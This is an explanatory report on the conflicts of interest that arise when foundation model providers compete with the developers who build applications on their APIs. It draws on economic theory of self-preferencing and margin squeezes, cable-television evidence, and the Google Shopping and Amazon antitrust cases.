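# Conflicts of interest when foundation model providers own downstream applications

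## How model providers came to compete with their own customers

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. The companies that train these models, called foundation model providers, sell access to other businesses, which use the models to build products such as coding assistants and legal research tools. These products for end users are called downstream applications. Providers also sell downstream applications of their own and own stakes in companies that make them. A start-up that sells a coding assistant may therefore buy its most important input from a provider whose own coding assistant competes with it.

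*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from a policy group at Vanderbilt University, calls the resulting conflicts of interest inherent and argues that the law should limit them. It is harder to tell whether those conflicts have changed what providers do, because most of the relevant decisions happen in private.

### What a developer buys, and what it cannot control

A provider normally keeps its model on servers that it runs or rents. Outside developers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. For example, when a lawyer submits a contract to a start-up's review software, the software adds instructions that the lawyer never sees and sends both to the provider. The model generates a reply, which the start-up's software turns into a marked-up document. The start-up never holds a copy of the model,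 and it pays by the token, a chunk of text that averages a little under one English word.

Many applications now let the model work as an agent, taking many steps in a row, such as opening files or running programs. The software that manages those steps is called a harness. A harness can be made by the model's provider (first-party) or by an outside company (third-party), and both kinds send requests to the same model.

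Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that start-ups buy access to models because training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a large start-up incubator, had AI at their core, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

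Customers' dependence on model providers starts with price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reports that on July 17, 2026, list prices for a million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. At the $30 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, a thousand-token reply costs three cents, and an agent that produces two hundred such replies in one job costs six dollars, plus the charge for input tokens. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) counts nearly 200 organisations that have each put more than a trillion tokens through its API. A provider that also sells a competing product can therefore hurt a customer without refusing it anything. It can raise the customer's costs, or it can set its wholesale token price so close to the retail price of its own application that an equally efficient competitor loses money on every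 sale. Competition lawyers call the second a margin squeeze.

Speed is easier to tamper with unnoticed. The provider sets how many requests a customer may send each minute and decides who waits when the servers are full. Slow responses make a coding assistant worse, and its users will probably blame the company whose name is on it. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about throttling partly because customers have trouble detecting it, though they grant that there are honest reasons for it, such as curbing spammers.

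The provider also chooses when outsiders get a new version of its model and when the old one is withdrawn. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' yearly survey of business spending on AI, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), attributes part of the coding tool Cursor's early success to the timing of its access to a new model. Cursor could offer Claude Sonnet 3.5 as soon as the model launched, while GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns, was limited by Microsoft's choice of partners. If a delay of a few months can make a Microsoft product lose its lead, a start-up has good reason to fear one.

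Last, the provider can simply stop selling, as Anthropic largely did to the coding tool Windsurf in 2025.

Developers can move away from a provider that competes with them. Many applications can switch between providers, and some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them elsewhere. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's latest survey, gives an average price of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models, against $0.70 for closed models. Cursor has used a Chinese open model as a base for its own. But according to the same report, only 10% of AI developers do post-training, the further training that fits a model to a particular business, and 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it. Strong engineering teams can realistically switch, but most spending has stayed with closed models. Open models handle 19% of the tokens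 that American businesses use and receive 4% of the money.

### From supplier to competitor

Coding shows how quickly a supplier can become a competitor. Outside companies opened the market. GitHub Copilot came first, then Cursor took much of its business, largely with other firms' models. Tully and colleagues put business spending on AI coding tools at $550 million in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the next edition of the survey, reports that the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while everyone else's coding products came to $10 billion. On those numbers, the labs' share of the market rose from roughly a quarter to about 70%.

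Menlo interprets this optimistically because the independent products still grew 2.9-fold. That growth is evidence against any claim that the labs have already shut their customers out, which competition economists call foreclosure. But the totals don't show why the labs grew so much faster. Their agents may be better. They may also have had better terms than outsiders could get, which would be self-preferencing, where a platform treats its own product better than the rival products that depend on it.

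A company that operates at two levels of a supply chain, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code, is vertically integrated. The simplest way to become vertically integrated is to build a product in-house. A company can also buy one, and OpenAI has been acquiring application developers in coding, personal finance and health technology. An acquisition can immediately change the developer's position, because its other model suppliers are now selling to a rival.

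Some providers hold stakes in downstream companies without controlling them. OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, a legal AI company whose product runs on OpenAI's models among others. Ramzanali and Rajan observe that OpenAI now has an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups, though they do not show that it has done so. Customers also invest in providers. Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI, and Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes Microsoft building OpenAI's models into its own products. The worry is that a customer with a large stake can press the provider for better treatment than its competitors get.

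The remaining kind of stake is one that an executive holds personally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has personal holdings in hundreds of start-ups. A decision by OpenAI that favours one of them might earn money for Altman even if it earns OpenAI nothing. An executive who sits on a customer's board has a similar conflict, because directors owe a duty to that customer.

Stucke and Ezrachi describe a benchmark for a competitive AI supply chain, in which every layer has several rivals and no firm works on more than one layer. Hardly any large provider fits it today, but that alone does not make the present arrangement harmful. Ramzanali and Wheeler, who want regulation, object to providers using their control of a model to hold back competing application developers, but they say outright that building applications is not the problem.

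### How large the market is, and who has it

Both of these policy papers put the market for model access at about three times its actual size. Ramzanali and Rajan write that businesses spent $37 billion on foundation model APIs in 2025, and Ramzanali and Wheeler write that payments for access passed $37 billion. Both cite Menlo Ventures but misread its report, in which $37 billion is all business spending on generative AI. Applications took $19 billion of that. The other $18 billion went to what Menlo calls infrastructure: $12.5 billion for model APIs, $4 billion for training and $1.5 billion for software that stores data and connects it to models.

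A mid-year update from Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that API spending had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, and Ramzanali and Rajan quote the $8.4 billion in a footnote. A market of that size could plausibly finish the year at $12.5 billion, but hardly at $37 billion. The error does little damage to their main argument, which rests on how much developers depend on the models, not on how much they spend. It does matter for comparing the model business with the applications built on it, because applications were the bigger market in 2025.

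Menlo puts business spending on deployed AI at $177 billion as of September 2026, up from $33 billion a year before. (The $33 billion is the old total without the $4 billion for training, so the definition seems to have changed.) Applications account for $77.3 billion. If the remaining categories are the same as in 2025, the rest is API access and a little data infrastructure, so the API market is just under $100 billion at most.

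These figures are uncertain. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the survey, describes the total as worldwide and annualised, while *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* treats the 2025 total as American spending only. The latter also finds that three widely cited estimates of business AI revenue published in 2025 differ by a factor of forty, mostly because people differ on what to count.

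Menlo's estimates of who receives the API money are as follows.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 69% |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% |

The leading provider has changed, and Google lost more than half its share in a single year. People who are less worried about concentration cite such shifts as evidence that a provider that mistreats its customers can lose them to whoever releases the next good model. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a string of short monopolies may be worse for developers than one long one, because in a fast-moving field a few months' advantage compounds. The table gives some support to each side. Customers do switch, but they switch among three companies that take nearly all the money and also sell applications, so a developer that leaves one provider will most likely end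 up with another that has the same conflict of interest.

Menlo, whose survey ranks Anthropic first, discloses that it invests in Anthropic. A competing survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, ranks OpenAI first, with an estimated share of about 56% of what large companies spend on models. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

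The two surveys may rank providers differently because of bias, or because they used different methods. Andreessen Horowitz polled 100 executives at very large corporations. Menlo's 2025 shares came from 495 American decision-makers, with answers weighted by company size, and included start-ups' applications, which would tend to help a provider that is strong in coding. The order also changes with the question. Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 33% of 162 companies named OpenAI's as their main platform for running agents, 24% named Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The same three companies lead on every measure, and that finding seems reliable.

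### Telling a conflict from a biased decision

The two venture firms are a fair example of a conflict of interest, a situation in which someone who has to make a judgement also has a stake in the outcome. The conflict exists whether or not the stake changes the judgement. A decision is biased if it would have gone differently without the stake. Conflicts are common and usually easy to document from a share register or a press release. Bias is harder to establish because outsiders mostly have to infer what would have happened without the stake.

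This sort of bias could affect three kinds of decision by a model provider. The first is access, meaning who gets the model, which version they get, and at what price and speed. The second is how strictly the provider enforces safety, for instance by withholding a model that could help criminals or suspending a customer whose product does harm. A stake in downstream applications could make a provider too strict with competitors or too lenient with its own products and those of its partners. The third is how the provider interprets and applies its usage policy, which sets out who may use the model and what they may do with it. For example, many providers forbid distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, and somebody at the provider has to decide whether a customer's project counts as distillation.

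All of these decisions have legitimate grounds, so a provider's stake in the outcome and an unwelcome decision are not enough to establish bias. The same five questions help to distinguish biased decisions from legitimate ones in every case from Windsurf to WhatsApp.

1. What stake existed when the provider made the decision? An investment that came later explains nothing.
2. What exactly did the provider decide? A cut-off or a price change with a date on it is much better evidence than a customer's impression that the service got worse.
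3. What reason did the provider give, and did it keep to that reason afterwards?
4. Did the provider treat a similarly situated party differently? Similarly situated customers are alike in every respect that could justify different treatment, such as volume, cost and risk.
5. What other explanation fits the facts? Servers run short, stolen accounts need closing, and a provider may want to starve a rival lab without caring at all about the application caught in between.

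The fourth question usually decides the matter, and it is the hardest for outsiders to answer. A harsh rule that applies equally to everyone is weak evidence of bias, even if it benefits the provider. But contracts are private, so a customer rarely knows what its competitors pay. Whether the comparison should include the provider's own application is also debatable. Ramzanali and Rajan would include it, along with any company in which the provider has a material interest. A provider could reply that its own team costs less to serve and poses less risk than outside customers do. That will sometimes be true, but telling when requires figures on cost and misuse that providers seldom publish.

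## When favouring one's own application pays

Avoiding a double markup is another innocent reason, besides lower cost and lower risk, for a provider to give its own application a better deal than outsiders get. When a supplier and its customer both have market power, each adds a markup, and the final price ends up higher than a single monopolist would charge. Common ownership removes one of the two markups. Economists call this problem double marginalisation, and *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) traces it to Augustin Cournot in 1838.

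### The double markup

Suppose demand for an application is P = 100 - Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. Each unit uses one unit of model access, and neither the model nor the application costs anything to run. An application firm that pays a wholesale price w earns (P - w)(100 - P), which is highest when P is halfway between w and 100. The provider can therefore expect to sell (100 - w)/2 units and earn w(100 - w)/2, which is highest at w = 50. The application firm then charges 75 and sells 25 units. The provider earns 1,250 and the application firm 625, for a total of 1,875.

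A single firm that owned both the model and the application would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. Users would pay a third less and buy twice as much. But a competing application firm that still paid 50 wholesale would have to match the retail price of 50, which would put it in a margin squeeze even if nobody intended to harm it.

The provider could also avoid the double markup without owning the application, by selling access at cost and charging a fixed fee. The application firm would then maximise its own profit by setting a retail price of 50, and the two could split the 2,500 profit. So the double markup is a good argument for a low internal price, but a much weaker one for refusing outsiders the same contract.

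Integration also has a drawback for the firm that integrates. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a model developer and a company that adapts models for use. The merged firm puts more effort into adapting the model because it pays no licence fee. But if it has to use its own model, it cannot switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt. GitHub Copilot seems to have had this problem when Microsoft's choice of partners limited the models it could offer.

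### Taking the profit once

The same numbers illustrate the classic argument that a monopolist has no reason to exclude rival applications. Suppose many application firms compete so hard that they sell at cost. At a wholesale price of 50, the retail price is also 50, users buy 50 units and the provider earns 2,500, the same as it would earn by owning every application. There is only one monopoly profit to collect, and the provider can collect all of it through the price of tokens.

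This argument, associated with the Chicago School of economics, did much to make American courts more tolerant of vertical integration from the late 1970s. Farrell and Weiser broaden it, arguing that anything that improves a platform's applications also raises what users will pay for the platform, so its owner has good reason to support those applications. In their example, a games console is worth $100 to each user if outside studios compete to make the games and $70 if the console maker monopolises them. Monopolising games would earn the console maker $20 per user but lower the price it could charge for the console by $30, so it would let the studios compete. If it could raise the console's value to $105 by adding good games of its own, it would do so, and users would be no worse off.

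Farrell and Weiser then list eight ways in which this reasoning can fail. Several of them fit AI providers rather well.

The most important reason for a provider to favour its own application is that a customer may become a competitor. Netscape's browser made Windows more useful, but it could also host other programs, and Microsoft feared that it would eventually make the choice of operating system unimportant. A coding assistant that lets users pick from several models puts AI labs in a similar position, because users become loyal to the assistant and treat the model as replaceable. Some application firms also train their own models. A lab may therefore accept lower profits this year to keep its customers from becoming rivals. Stucke and Ezrachi describe similar behaviour in the big digital ecosystems, whose owners can suppress innovations that threaten their business and promote those that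 support it.

A platform owner may also favour its own application so that it can charge different customers different prices. In Farrell and Weiser's example, a cable company makes a high margin on premium channels, so it has a reason to block streaming video over its broadband lines, even though streaming makes the broadband more valuable. At list prices, a million tokens cost the same whether they are used to draft a merger agreement or a school essay. A provider with its own legal product can charge law firms more, but this is harder if an independent company resells the same tokens cheaply.

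A platform owner can also threaten to withhold access unless an inventor hands over a new application on poor terms. The inventor may agree, but the next inventor will see what happened and may decide not to develop an application.

Even Chicago economists accept an exception for price regulation. If a regulator holds the platform's price below the profit-maximising level, the owner can no longer collect its full profit there and has a reason to collect the rest in applications. This was a large part of the US government's case against the AT&T telephone monopoly. No regulator caps token prices at present, but a cap without a requirement to treat rival applications equally would give providers a new motive to exclude them.

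Fear of regulation can have a similar effect. Suppose a firm could make $10 per customer by monopolising applications, and that opening the platform would add either $6 or $12 to its value, with equal chances. The best plan is to open it and close it again if the added value turns out to be only $6. If the law forbids closing a platform once it is open, the firm compares a certain $10 with an average of $9 and never opens it.

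Managers can also misjudge what is profitable. Farrell, a former chief economist at two American regulators, and Weiser report that in their experience businesspeople are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product, even when helping would be profitable. So showing that a provider would lose money by favouring its own application doesn't show that it treats everyone alike. One of the remaining two exceptions concerns strategic dealings with regulators, and the other concerns applications that people also use without the platform.

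All eight are reasons for a monopolist to close a platform that it ought to open. Farrell and Weiser see no comparable reasons for it to open a platform that it ought to close.

### Raising a rival's costs

The single-profit argument is mostly about driving competitors out, but a firm can also gain by weakening competitors that stay in business. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive, and the reward comes later, if at all. A competitor whose costs rise cuts its output straight away, so the firm that raised them can immediately increase its price or take more of the market. A firm also doesn't need more money than its competitors to do this. For example, a compulsory product standard may cost a dominant firm very little and shut out everybody else.

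Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a provider when the market price rises by more than the provider's own average cost does. Suppose a provider's new terms add $2 to what it costs outside applications to serve each user. If the market price then rises by $1.20 and the provider's own cost per user rises by $0.10, the provider earns $1.10 more on each existing user, even if no one switches to its application. The gain disappears if users would abandon the product at the smallest price increase, so the tactic works best where people can't easily do without the application.

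Salop and Scheffman describe the vertical price squeeze as a case of this, in which the integrated firm gives up some profit upstream and gains more downstream. They concede that a monopoly supplier has no need of a squeeze if its customers must use the input in fixed proportions, which is the single-profit case again, but they think few industries are like that. AI applications don't use tokens in fixed proportions, because a developer facing higher token prices can shorten its prompts or send easy requests to a cheaper model. A provider therefore can't be sure of collecting its whole profit through the token price.

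### The arithmetic of a cut-off

A cut-off costs a provider the wholesale margin on every user of the rival application. In return it gains the margin on its own application for the users who come over. The cut-off therefore pays when

share of users who switch × margin on the provider's own application > wholesale margin lost.

If the provider earns $8 a month from each user of the rival application and $16 from each user of its own, favouring its own application pays when more than half of the users who leave the rival switch to it. That could plausibly happen if the rival depends completely on this one model and has to close.

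If the rival can use another model, most of its users will stay. If 10% switch, the provider gains $1.60 and loses $8 for each of the rival's users. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of a provider that sells API access and competes with its customers, similarly finds that the incentive to foreclose is weaker where developers can easily replace one model with another. It is stronger where a product depends on one model's particular features, on the amount of text it can take in at once, or on fine-tuning (further training on the developer's own data).

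Slowing a rival down is cheaper than cutting it off, because the provider keeps collecting $8 for each user who stays. Suppose the rival has a hundred users and slow replies drive away twelve, eight to the provider's application and four to a third company. The provider earns an extra $8 on each of the eight and loses $8 on each of the four, for a net gain of $32. If it cut the rival off completely and ten of the hundred users moved to its application, it would lose $640. The threshold is still one half, but it now applies only to the users who leave. This is one reason to worry more about throttling than about refusals to sell.

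A cut-off also damages the provider's reputation, because other customers notice it and may start to look for another supplier. A slowdown that customers can't detect does little damage of this kind. Farrell and Weiser describe platform companies that take care not to compete with their customers, and suggest that AT&T may have spun off its equipment business, Lucent, partly to reassure buyers who competed with the rest of AT&T.

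When the provider's servers are full, it can sell any capacity it takes from a rival to the next customer in the queue at the same margin, so it no longer loses the $8. Favouring its own application then pays even if only 10% of the rival's customers switch to it.

### What a small stake changes

Many providers own only a small share of an application company. Suppose a provider holds 5% of a company that runs on its model and makes $10 of profit per user. If a rival's user moves to that company, the provider still earns its $8 wholesale margin, plus 50 cents as its share of the profit. Cutting off the rival loses the provider $8 per user, so it is profitable only if about 94% of the rival's users move to the company. With a 30% stake, the threshold is still about 73%. It would be unusual for so many users to move to one company.

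The incentive is different when capacity is rationed. If the provider has room for one more user's requests, it earns $8.50 by serving the investee and $8 by serving the rival. The extra fifty cents is small, but the provider loses no sale by favouring the investee. The same applies when only one of two customers can get early access to a new model. A provider that maximises profit would favour the investee every time, and each decision would look like ordinary queueing to outsiders.

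All of this assumes that the people who allocate capacity take the company's other interests into account. They may not know about the stake, or their bonuses may depend only on API revenue.

### Evidence from cable television

The best measurement of how integrated firms behave comes from American pay television. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies regional sports networks, the channels that show local teams' games. Cable companies own many of these channels and also sell television packages to households. Their satellite competitors, DirecTV and Dish, need the same channels, much as a coding start-up needs a model from a lab that has its own coding assistant. Federal program access rules generally required cable companies to supply competitors with the channels they owned, but a loophole let the owners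 of channels in Philadelphia and San Diego withhold them.

The researchers used data from 2000 to 2010 on viewing, subscriptions, prices and channel fees to estimate what each channel was worth to each distributor. When a distributor carried a channel it owned more widely than the channel's estimated value would explain, they took this as a sign of efficiency. They inferred the motive to foreclose from the two cities where owners refused to supply rivals. They then simulated the 2007 market for 26 networks with no common ownership, with common ownership and access rules, and with common ownership but no access rules.

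| Average change compared with no common ownership | With access rules | Without access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage of the channel by cable systems | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Cable prices | -1.2% | -1.1% |
| Fees that rival distributors pay for the channel | -0.7% | +17.1% |
| Satellite companies' profits | -2.2% | -3.2% |
| Total welfare per household per month | +$0.43 | +$0.38 |
| Channels withheld from a rival | none, by assumption | 4 of 26 |

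The first column shows the efficiency effect. Cable prices fell by 67 cents a month on average, mainly because the double markup shrank. The foreclosure effect is the difference between the columns. Without the rules, owners would withhold four channels from competitors and charge them 18% more for the rest than with the rules. Consumers gain on average with or without the rules, but the satellite companies lose in both cases, even when they keep full access, so harm to a competitor is poor evidence of harm to the public.

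The averages don't show how much the results varied between markets. In the four markets where owners would withhold the channel, the welfare gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In all four, the owner's cables reached more than 85% of the homes in the area. This follows from the cut-off calculation, because withholding the channel is profitable only if rivals' customers can switch to the owner's service.

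The study also measured how far managers take a sister company's profits into account. When cable companies set prices and chose channels, they valued each dollar earned by their own channel at 79 cents. When channels decided whether to supply a competitor, they valued each dollar their parent would gain from a refusal at a full dollar, and perhaps more. The second estimate is less certain, because it comes from two cities and is only a lower bound. Crawford and colleagues set this weight at 1.4 in their main simulations. At a weight of 2, the average gain to consumers without access rules falls from 1.3% to 0.4%, and at 3 it becomes a small loss.

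It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. An AI provider is like a cable company that reaches every home, in that almost any customer of a rival application can sign up for the provider's own. But a developer can often replace one good model with another, whereas no other channel shows the same team's games. The study also leaves out investment, which may matter more in AI because developers are still deciding what to build and may build less if they expect the provider to squeeze them.

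### What the AI models add

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, do include investment by application firms. In their model, one provider sells fine-tuning and model access to two competing companies, such as two makers of legal assistants. The provider sets its prices first. Each company then decides how much of its own data to use for fine-tuning, which determines the quality of its product, and finally sets its retail price. Demand for the first company's product is

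d₁ = 1 - p₁ - a(p₁ - p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ - q₂),

where p is price, q is quality, and a and b measure how fiercely the two compete on price and on quality. The cost of fine-tuning, for the provider's computers and for the companies' preparation of data, rises with the square of the amount of data.

Stronger competition on quality always makes consumers better off in this model. It also raises the provider's profit and lowers the profits of both application companies. Stronger competition on price reduces the companies' margins, which gives them less reason to improve their products. When computing and data preparation are cheap, the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices and consumers are worse off. Cheaper computing helps consumers and the provider but can reduce the application companies' profits.

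The provider here owns no application and faces no competing provider, so the model can't show whether favouritism would be profitable. It partly supports Farrell and Weiser's view that a platform owner benefits from a lively applications market, since the provider gains when its customers compete on quality. But it can be worse off when they compete on price, so a provider has a stake in how its customers compete even when it has no product of its own in their market. The link between thin margins and weak investment would presumably also hold for a developer whose margin the provider is squeezing. Users would then miss out on product improvements too, a loss that a comparison of prices wouldn't capture.

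### Competition between providers

Those who doubt that regulation is needed reply that most of the theory assumes one dominant supplier, whereas there are several strong ones. Application firms usually deal with more than one, which makes foreclosure difficult. The doubters also see a sensible division of labour, in which the labs and their backers supply money and computing power and the application firms supply knowledge of a trade. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, had lawyers and engineers spend 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning. A lab that drove such customers away would have to do this work itself in every industry it wanted to serve.

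This reply works where switching is easy, and the 10% example shows why. It is weaker when all the alternative suppliers have applications too, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. A lab without an application gains by supplying a developer at any margin above zero. A lab that would gain 10% of the developer's users by refusing, at $16 each, does better to refuse than to accept less than $1.60 per user. Competition between labs with applications could therefore push the wholesale margin down from $8 towards $1.60, but no further.

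## Google Shopping, Amazon and Facebook: earlier platforms that competed with their users

Economists can work out when a provider would profit from favouring its own application. Finding out whether a company has done so requires comparing how it treats its own product and rival products, or reading what its managers wrote. Outsiders have done one or both for three older platforms. Google ran a search engine and a price-comparison service, Amazon ran a marketplace and sold its own goods there, and Facebook let outside apps use its users' friend lists while building similar features itself.

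### Google Shopping

A comparison shopping site gathers offers for the same product from many online shops and sends buyers to the shop they choose. It needs visitors to attract shops, and a large share of its visitors come from search engines. In most of Europe, Google handles more than 90% of searches.

Google launched its comparison shopping service, Froogle, in Europe in 2004, when competitors were already established there. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on its decision against Google, quotes the words "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document. From 2008, Google treated its own comparison results differently from its competitors'.

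Google ranked competing comparison-shopping sites with its general search algorithms, which included adjustments that pushed down certain kinds of page. One of these, Panda, was meant to catch pages with little original content, and comparison sites have little because they list other shops' offers. Competitors appeared as plain blue links, and even the highest-ranked one appeared on page four on average. Google exempted its own comparison results from these algorithms and showed them in boxes with pictures, at or near the top of page one.

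The ten ordinary results on the first page receive about 95% of the clicks, and the first result on page two receives about 1%. Some of that gap exists because better results rank higher, so the Commission also looked at what happens when the same result moves. It found that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

Traffic to Google's comparison service then grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France. The losses at competing sites are better evidence, because Google's service had been doing poorly and its growth took years. The Commission found that traffic dropped suddenly after the demotions, by 85% at certain British sites, up to 92% at German ones and 80% at French ones, and that no other factor explained the drops. Some sites recovered part of the traffic, but never all of it.

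In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, an amount based on the comparison service's revenue in the 13 countries concerned. It also ordered Google to use the same methods to position and display competitors' results as it used for its own, and left Google to decide how to comply.

Google appealed twice. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021 but threw out the Commission's finding that the practice had also harmed competition in general search, because it thought the Commission hadn't proved this. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in September 2024, ending the case almost fourteen years after the Commission opened it (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024).

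### When self-preferencing breaks EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) does not make it illegal in general for a dominant company to favor its own product, a practice known as self-preferencing. The practice is an abuse of dominance if it both departs from "competition on the merits", which roughly means winning through a better or cheaper product, and could exclude equally efficient competitors or hinder their growth, even if it has not yet done so.

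The judges found that Google had broken the law because of how the market worked. Comparison sites depended on Google's traffic, and losing it could start a vicious circle, since a site with fewer visitors attracts fewer shops and becomes less useful. Users concentrated on the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible were the most relevant. Apps, text ads and other search engines couldn't effectively replace the lost visitors. Google was also using its dominance in search, a market that is hard to enter, to gain ground in comparison shopping, where it wasn't dominant.

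Google defended itself with its own experiments, which compared search pages with and without the boxes and found that removing them made no material difference to competitors' traffic. The Court answered that the abuse combined two practices, promoting Google's service and demoting the others, so an experiment that removed only one couldn't measure the effect of both. That reasoning is sound, but if Google's results were right, the demotions caused most of the lost traffic, and the Commission had no objection to the demotion criteria as such. Google could apparently have complied by applying the same algorithms to its own service, but equal treatment doesn't guarantee competitors any customers, and they might have stayed on page four of the results.

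The Court also distinguished giving competitors access on discriminatory terms from refusing them access. Under a 1998 case called Bronner, a dominant company that has built something for its own use can usually refuse to share it. It must share only if the thing is indispensable to the competitor, a refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the company has no objective justification. Google had let comparison sites into its search results on discriminatory terms, so the Commission didn't have to meet this strict standard. In February 2025 the same court relaxed the standard in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for car displays. It held that indispensability isn't required when the owner developed the platform for other companies to use as well.

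Model APIs are meant for other companies to use, so a dominant AI provider would risk breaching EU competition law if it slowed down a competing application, and probably also if it cut one off without a good reason. Proving dominance would be harder. EU courts generally presume it from a lasting market share of 50% or more, and Anthropic's 55% of business API spending in Menlo Ventures' survey is too recent to count as lasting. Developers can also replace a model more easily than comparison sites could replace Google.

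### Amazon's rankings

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to the products of independent sellers, and its search results largely determine what shoppers see. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. This gave them 228,281 results from 3,019 real searches by 184 people. They then estimated

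rank = α × Amazon brand + β × sponsored + γ × other characteristics + search effect.

Rank 1 is the top of the page. "Amazon brand" is 1 for Amazon's own brands and 0 for the rest, and "sponsored" works the same way for products whose sellers paid for their place. The other characteristics include price, reviews, delivery speed, stock and how closely the title matches the search terms. The search effect limits the comparison to products in the same search. A negative α means Amazon's brands appear higher up the page than similar products.

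Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 positions higher than other products before adjusting for other product characteristics and 3.8 positions higher afterward, so their low prices and many reviews explained part of the initial advantage. Paying for a sponsored place raised a product by 6.6 positions. Across several versions of the analysis, Amazon's brands got 30% to 60% of the boost that a seller gets by paying. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, got no significant boost.

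The weakness of this design is that the researchers couldn't see how often people click on or buy each product. If shoppers buy Amazon's batteries more often than their price and reviews would predict, an impartial algorithm would also rank them near the top.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, partly avoided this problem by looking for sudden changes in rankings. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above similar products from others. The Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023 and gave it six months to comply. Waldfogel ran the same 100 searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites from mid-2023 to March 2024. Until the end of October, Amazon's products ranked about 30 positions higher than their characteristics predicted.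 That advantage then fell abruptly to about 20 positions, while the rankings of other major brands stayed the same. Shoppers' preferences presumably didn't change that quickly, so Amazon probably changed something.

The law's effect is less clear. Amazon products that stayed in the results dropped only about two places on average, so most of the shift came from changes in which Amazon products appeared at all. Amazon would have produced a similar pattern by cutting back its range of own brands. The shift also happened outside the EU, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in the same month that the EU named it a gatekeeper, so it's hard to know how much of the shift the law caused. Amazon maintains that its ranking is neutral.

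Even if Amazon's ranking is biased, shoppers may lose little by it. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), a later field experiment, used the extension to hide Amazon's brands from some participants and random products from others. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, and didn't search longer or go to other shops. Using a model of demand based on these choices, the researchers estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce shoppers' surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what they pay, by 5.5%. They also estimated that moving the brands down the rankings to where their characteristics would put them would leave shoppers slightly worse off, because some people prefer those brands. The experiment lasted about eight weeks, so it can't show whether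 independent sellers would invest more if they trusted the rankings. Fradkin disclosed that he was about to join Amazon and that the team had finished the research before his appointment.

### What Amazon learned from its sellers

A marketplace owner also finds out which products sell. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, collected data on 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013, and checked them again ten months later. By then Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It sold the same products as the independent sellers, rather than copies under its own brand.

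Amazon was more likely to start selling a product that was popular, well reviewed and expensive, and less likely to do so if sellers had to answer many customer questions about it. To measure the effect of Amazon's entry, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had started selling with a similar one that it hadn't. The products Amazon had started selling were priced about the same, but their shipping was cheaper and they sold better. Third-party sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering these products, and affected sellers cut the number of products they listed on Amazon by about 24% compared with unaffected sellers.

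Zhu and Liu can't show that Amazon used private sales data, since it could have used public bestseller rankings and reviews. They argue that coincidence is unlikely, partly because a seller's use of Amazon's warehouses predicted Amazon's choices even after they controlled for other characteristics. But Amazon was somewhat less likely to compete with sellers who used its warehouses, even though it knew more about their products, which weakens the argument.

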